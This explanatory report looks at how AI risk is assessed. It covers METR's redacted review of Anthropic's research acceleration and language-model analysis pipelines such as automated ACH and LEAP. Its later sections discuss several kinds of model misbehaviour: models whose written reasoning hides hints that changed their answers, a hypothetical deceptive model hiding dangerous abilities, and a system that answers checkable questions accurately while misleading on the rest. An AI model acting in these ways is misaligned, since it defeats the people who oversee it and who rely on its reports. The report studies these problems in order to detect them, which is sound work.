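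Anthropic withholds the information on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, calls it "highly commercially sensitive" in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter declining to give a British House of Commons committee the full report. White accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off.

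The safety reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI is advancing too quickly, publishing a guide to speeding it up is unlikely to improve safety. But the same redactions would also protect Anthropic from competitors, so readers can't tell from the redactions alone which motive mattered more. The safety argument is also much stronger against publishing the report than against showing it to a few people in confidence. Byrne, who chairs the committee, made this point in a reply on the same day (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

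Under ICD 206, intelligence agencies similarly remove the sourcing before they release a report to the public. But usually many officials across several agencies have the clearance to look up the sources. For the redacted evidence about Anthropic, one small team has that access.

METR's access still adds a lot, because someone who looked only at released models could mistake a lasting acceleration for a single jump. Including Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible, and Mowshowitz notes that it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

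METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, and readers needed the private version to see how much the choice between them mattered.

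METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement makes METR's agreement about the catastrophic risks more believable.

Even so, METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Under the Admiralty code, a reader might give METR a B or even an A, but would have to give the redacted evidence a 6. It helps to ask how likely METR would be to publish the same conclusion if the hidden evidence were weak. Its record of criticising Anthropic makes that less likely. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR's staff can make mistakes that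 outsiders can't catch.

The amount of secrecy varies between assessments. For *METR's Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report (2025)*, Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what readers would miss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Working with AI companies therefore doesn't have to mean near-total secrecy about the best evidence, though the pace of research may be a more sensitive subject than those of the earlier assessments.

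Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different groups see different amounts of detail. A regulator or parliamentary committee might see everything, approved researchers might see most of it, and the public might see the conclusions and a list of what is missing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a version with fewer levels. The company gives deep access to evaluators rather than the public because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. It is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

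A second evaluator could check whether METR drew reasonable conclusions from the hidden evidence. But if both received the same files from Anthropic, their agreement would be weak evidence that the files were complete. To test that, an evaluator would need to choose what to inspect, run some of the unreleased models itself and compare the results with Anthropic's scores.

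## When language models carry out the analysis

A team with 300 news reports and three rival explanations has 900 cells to fill in an ACH table. Few teams have time for that, but a small language model can do it for less than a dollar. Developers have therefore built pipelines, programs that split an analysis into stages and send each piece of work to a language model as a separate request. Some pipelines forecast better than a model that reads all the evidence at once. Others produce reports that look methodical, but nobody has shown that the method improved the results.

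### From search to report

Suppose someone asks a pipeline why reports of data breaches in Japan jumped in October 2026. It would typically work through six stages.

The analysis starts with a search, in which the model writes queries and the software fetches articles. Anyone who wants to mislead the analysis can publish something for the search to find. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a platform that follows world events through posts on X without supervision, and reports weaknesses in handling adversarial content. More searching doesn't necessarily help. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose a statistical model first and then search for the numbers it needed. On 37 questions, these agents made half as many searches as agents that searched first, and their starting estimates were slightly more accurate.

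Next, the model extracts signals, such as a dated statement that investigators found an AI attack tool on a company's network. It can easily extract something the article doesn't support. In *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, a draft from May 2026, Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin used a language model to check facts that GPT-4o mini had extracted from news stories, and found 15.5 per cent of them clearly unsupported. Requiring a word-for-word quotation for each fact, along with other changes to the instructions, cut this only to 11.8 per cent. A quotation shows that the words are in the article, but not that the news is recent. The rate fell to about zero once the developers blocked two outlets that republished old stories.

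In the classification stage, the model sorts the signals by indicator and groups those from the same source. It then lists hypotheses. For Japan, these might be new AI tools, an attack on a shared supplier, or companies searching harder.

The model then fills in a matrix of evidence and hypotheses. A good matrix may show that the evidence can't settle the question. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a software tool for structured argument. In one example, the tool compared two opposed five-year judgments about dependence on China for magnets. Much of the evidence described conditions that both judgments shared, so it favoured neither. The exercise did show that what mattered was how fast manufacturers outside China could expand.

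Finally, the model writes the report, and its answer may not be based on the earlier work. Cao and colleagues observe that ordinary forecasting agents often list their evidence, weigh it in prose and then give a probability that isn't calculated from it.

### What the name of a stage proves

These stages closely resemble Pirolli and Card's path from sources to report. Designers borrow such models of human analysis hoping that a language model will make fewer mistakes if it follows a careful analyst's steps. Aperstein and colleagues, for example, justify their design with Heuer's method and Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. But Heuer designed his table partly to make up for people's limited memory, and a language model can take in hundreds of pages in one request. A step that helps a person may not help the model, so developers have to test it again with the model.

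Labelling a step also doesn't show that the model carried it out. If a developer names a stage "hypothesis testing" and asks the model to test whether criminals used AI, the model can write a convincing paragraph without checking any new evidence. The log of a real test should contain a prediction that could have failed, the evidence the pipeline compared it with, and the result that would have counted against the hypothesis. The developer can also give the stage a hypothesis known to be false, which a real test should reject.

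The methodology page of *Emerging Cybersecurity Trends & AI Governance* (2025), a web report on AI threats, describes five phases, ten "logic primitives" such as observe and infer, and more than 50 "cognitive processes". One of these processes is called "Hypothesis Testing", but the page doesn't give a hypothesis that was tested or a result. It also claims "100% traceability" and "97% higher auditability" than traditional approaches, without defining auditability or describing a comparison. The page gives no source beside its statement that five firms control 89 per cent of specialised AI infrastructure. Any measurements behind these claims belong next to them. The team could have measured auditability by asking reviewers to trace the same number of claims in two reports and counting how many they managed in each.

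### An automated form of ACH

Aperstein and colleagues turn ACH into a formula. The model first writes indicators that should distinguish one hypothesis from another. It then rates how well each article matches each indicator, from 0 to 1, and how strongly each indicator supports or contradicts each hypothesis, from −1 to 1. The score of a hypothesis *h* is

$$\text{Score}(h) = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij} \times I_{jh} \times d_j$$

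Here *A* is the match between article *i* and indicator *j*, *I* is the indicator's bearing on the hypothesis, and *d* is a weight for how well the indicator distinguishes between the hypotheses. The weight is the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses (their average squared distance from the mean). The pipeline chooses the hypothesis with the highest score.

The ratings below are invented for the Japanese example.

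| Indicator | New AI tools | Shared supplier | Searching harder | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find traces of AI attack tools | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Many victims use the same supplier | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Companies report more breaches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last indicator fits all three explanations equally well, so its weight is zero. Heuer's fourth step has the same effect, because it sets aside evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart.

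Suppose that one article matches the supplier indicator at 0.9 and doesn't mention AI tools, while another matches the AI indicator at 0.9 and the supplier indicator at 0.1. The scores are 0.35 for AI tools, 0.5 for a shared supplier and −0.85 for searching harder, so the pipeline picks the supplier. If the search also returns a rewritten copy of the second article, AI tools score 0.93 and the supplier 0.55. The copy adds no new information, but it changes the pipeline's answer to AI tools. The draft's software removes articles with matching web addresses or headlines, so it could miss a rewritten copy.

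The formula counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it, which avoids the trouble Heuer's count of minuses can cause. But it has no term for base rates, and it outputs a single choice without a probability. The weights also exaggerate strong ratings. With two hypotheses, an indicator rated 1 and −1 counts eight times as much as one rated 0.5 and −0.5, because halving the ratings also cuts the indicator's weight to a quarter.

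Nobody yet knows whether this method works. The draft lists every result for its own system as "TBD", yet concludes that structured reasoning beats free-form reasoning. In its only pilot result, two simple prompts without the matrix did no better on 79 questions than always choosing the most common answer.

### A similar system with results

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested a method that closely resembles automated ACH and uses Bayes' rule. The model receives one piece of evidence at a time and describes how strongly that evidence supports each possible answer. Software converts the descriptions into likelihoods and combines them with a base rate. It keeps only one item from each group that shares a source. It also repeats the requests and gives an item less weight if the model's responses disagree.

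The researchers compared this with a single request in which the same model read the same evidence and gave a forecast. LEAP chose the right answer more often with all five models tested. The gain ranged from about two percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to eight for Grok 4.20 Fast. Brier scores improved for three models and barely changed for the other two.

They then removed parts of the method on a subset of the questions.

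| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single request with all the evidence | 0.269 |
| Single request, with a base rate supplied | 0.251 |
| LEAP without the base rate | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping evidence by source | 0.230 |
| LEAP without repeated requests | 0.222 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 |

Without the base rate, LEAP did worse than the single request. ACH in its usual form also leaves out the base rate. When the researchers stopped grouping evidence by source, so that copies could count as separate items, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy rose from 9 to 16 percentage points.

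LEAP can only interpret evidence that someone has already collected. Its test questions included searches for existing facts as well as forecasts, and most of the five models were small or fast versions. The results are stronger evidence for the design than for any particular forecast about AI risk.

### When structure helps a forecast

Simply telling a model to reason in a structured way does much less. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Their main analysis found no prompt that reliably improved accuracy. A simpler analysis found small gains when the prompt asked for base rates or for the number of similar cases out of 100 in which the event would happen. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning pushed forecasts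 further from 50 per cent and made the Brier score worse by about 0.03.

These models are old now, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. Still, the contrast with LEAP suggests that it matters whether the model or ordinary software does the arithmetic. LEAP's models judge one item at a time, and software calculates the final probability.

Cao and colleagues also leave the last step to software. Their agents start with a probability, taken from a statistical model if one suits the question, then multiply the odds by a factor for each relevant development the model leaves out. The researchers tested this on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that were resolved in April and May 2026. With this method, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.123 on Polymarket and 0.087 on Kalshi, compared with 0.134 and 0.103 as an ordinary search agent.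 The markets' own prices scored 0.149 and 0.106.

Because the factors were written down, the researchers could look for the causes of errors. For questions about share prices, a language model with hindsight rated 73 per cent of the factors as pointing the right way and 66 per cent as about the right size. GPT-5.4 overstated factors much more often than it understated them, and missed about a quarter of those it could have found. In one group of forecasts, its search summary often mentioned news of a ceasefire involving Iran, but it included that news in the calculation only about half the time.

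The most useful part of this method is the starting probability, which can be calculated for a share price from its long history. Analysts would have no such history for an AI-assisted epidemic, although risks of this kind are where they most need a starting probability.

In other tests, the benefit depended on the model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had agents keep a running record of their estimate, the evidence on each side and the open questions. On a scale where chance scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70 to 73 and Gemini 3 Flash from 70 to 72, but GPT-5.4 didn't improve. Murphy also tried an explicit Bayesian calculation using likelihoods from the model, and found it less accurate than letting the model revise its own estimate. That result conflicts with LEAP's, so handing the arithmetic to software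 doesn't always make forecasts more accurate.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, studied an earlier step, generating hypotheses. They gave 15 models a library of 12 structured analytic techniques, including ACH, and had another language model compare the resulting hypotheses with those the models produced unaided. The unaided models' ratings spanned about 360 points. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. Weak models didn't consistently gain more than strong ones. In some cases the techniques seem to have shrunk the set of hypotheses, although ACH is meant to do the opposite. The ratings reflect the judge model's opinion of the hypotheses and don't measure whether they were true.

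The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence for forecasting agents mixed and reports that removing the language model from a forecasting system sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. Developers therefore need to test each model with and without each stage.

### Grades on intelligence standards

A pipeline's report can also be well written but badly sourced. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a study in which John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against American intelligence tradecraft standards and compared them with human analysts. The models did best at analysing alternatives, explaining why a finding mattered and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions and judgments.

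Readers depend on those weaker skills to decide how far to trust a report, while the stronger skills make it persuasive. The summary doesn't give model versions or the size of the differences, so the results may not apply to current systems. Marcoci's experiment with 15 raters showed that human graders also apply these standards inconsistently.

### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A machine-written citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because a real source doesn't support the claim. William Walters and Esther Wilder measured the first problem in 2023 by having ChatGPT write short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of the works it cited, and GPT-4 18 per cent. Neither model could search the web. A model that can search is less likely to invent a source because it can copy the details from a page it has opened, and software can catch many invented references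 by looking them up.

The second problem is harder to catch because someone has to read the source. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, the sources it cited didn't support about 30 per cent of its statements. Nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o and the models in the 2023 study are well behind current systems, so these figures are better evidence of the kinds of error to check for than of today's error rates.

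Another model can do some of the checking, but it makes mistakes too. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, asked several systems to sort claims about RAND-style policy research into six categories of truthfulness, which distinguish, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from an unsupported one. The systems got 48 to 54 per cent right, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing, but this is not accurate enough for them to approve a report's citations unaided. Giving models smaller tasks may help. *Can AI Validate Science?* reports that models matched claims in research papers to the supporting evidence more accurately when they took the claims one at a time, though this used more computing power.

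Aperstein and colleagues' draft has an example of the second problem. It cites the study by Dhami, Belton and Mandel as finding that ACH reduces selection bias when people apply it rigorously. The study is real, but it found mixed evidence on confirmation bias and signs that ACH may increase error. A program that only checked whether the reference existed would have accepted the citation.

### Written reasoning and the causes of an answer

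Many pipelines save the model's written reasoning, and readers may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the record is accurate by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

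In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI break-in, the added evidence changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote much more than how it acted.

Despite these experiments, written reasoning may still be useful. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its explanation may have little connection to the answer. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the written steps probably reveal more about how the model reached its answer. But an analyst can't tell from a fluent explanation which case applies.

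Changing the evidence is a better way to test its influence on a forecast than reading the explanation. In LEAP, users can remove one item, recalculate the forecast and see how much that item mattered. If the forecast hardly changes, the item wasn't decisive, regardless of the explanation in the report. The calculation doesn't show why the model rated an item as strong evidence. To investigate that, an analyst could change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the newspaper's city, and see whether the rating changes.

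### Using AI to judge the risks of AI

Relying on an AI system's judgment is circular when the analyst is trying to find out whether such systems are reliable. Suppose an analyst asks an advanced model whether advanced models hide dangerous abilities, and it answers that they don't. An honest model with no such abilities and a deceptive model hiding them would both give that answer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer provides almost no evidence. But if the same model gives the number of breach reports that Japan's regulator received, anyone can check it against the regulator's table. Circularity is a much smaller problem for finding documents than for estimating the chance of a disaster.

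Even without deception, a model making an estimate may share the blind spots of the model it is assessing, because models learn from much of the same text. SaferAI's simulated experts had this weakness. Language models also grade many of the tests described above, including the hypotheses in Zhong and colleagues' study. Human experts also judged 1,500 of the comparisons in that study. Across all fields, the experts and the model ranked the competitors very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In biomedical science the correlation was only 0.53, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use such a judge on biological risks.

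Human review is the most obvious check, and Beyer's method already requires it. Reviewers can't read everything, but they can check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the 900 cells in a matrix are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Sampling cells won't reveal a hypothesis that the model never listed, so at least one person should write their own list of hypotheses before seeing the model's. Reviewers should also open the sources, because a model's summary can hide errors.

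Analysts can also compare answers from different developers' models. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that they often make the same ones. In one large set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So agreement between two leading models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

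The third check is to score the system on questions about events in the near future, because the answers to old questions may appear in its search results. Murphy filtered search results by date in several ways, but an audit still found later information in 1.5 per cent of the remaining results. For AI risk, the questions could cover next month's ransomware attacks or the next model's test scores.

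A good score on such questions doesn't show that the system is right about a catastrophe. A system that could recognise which answers people would check could be accurate on those and misleading on the rest. This is a version of Jackson and colleagues' worry that capable models could skew risk estimates. Analysts can make the two kinds of question harder to tell apart by mixing them in the same format. They can also present the same evidence twice, once naming the system's own developer and once naming a competitor, and compare the two estimates.
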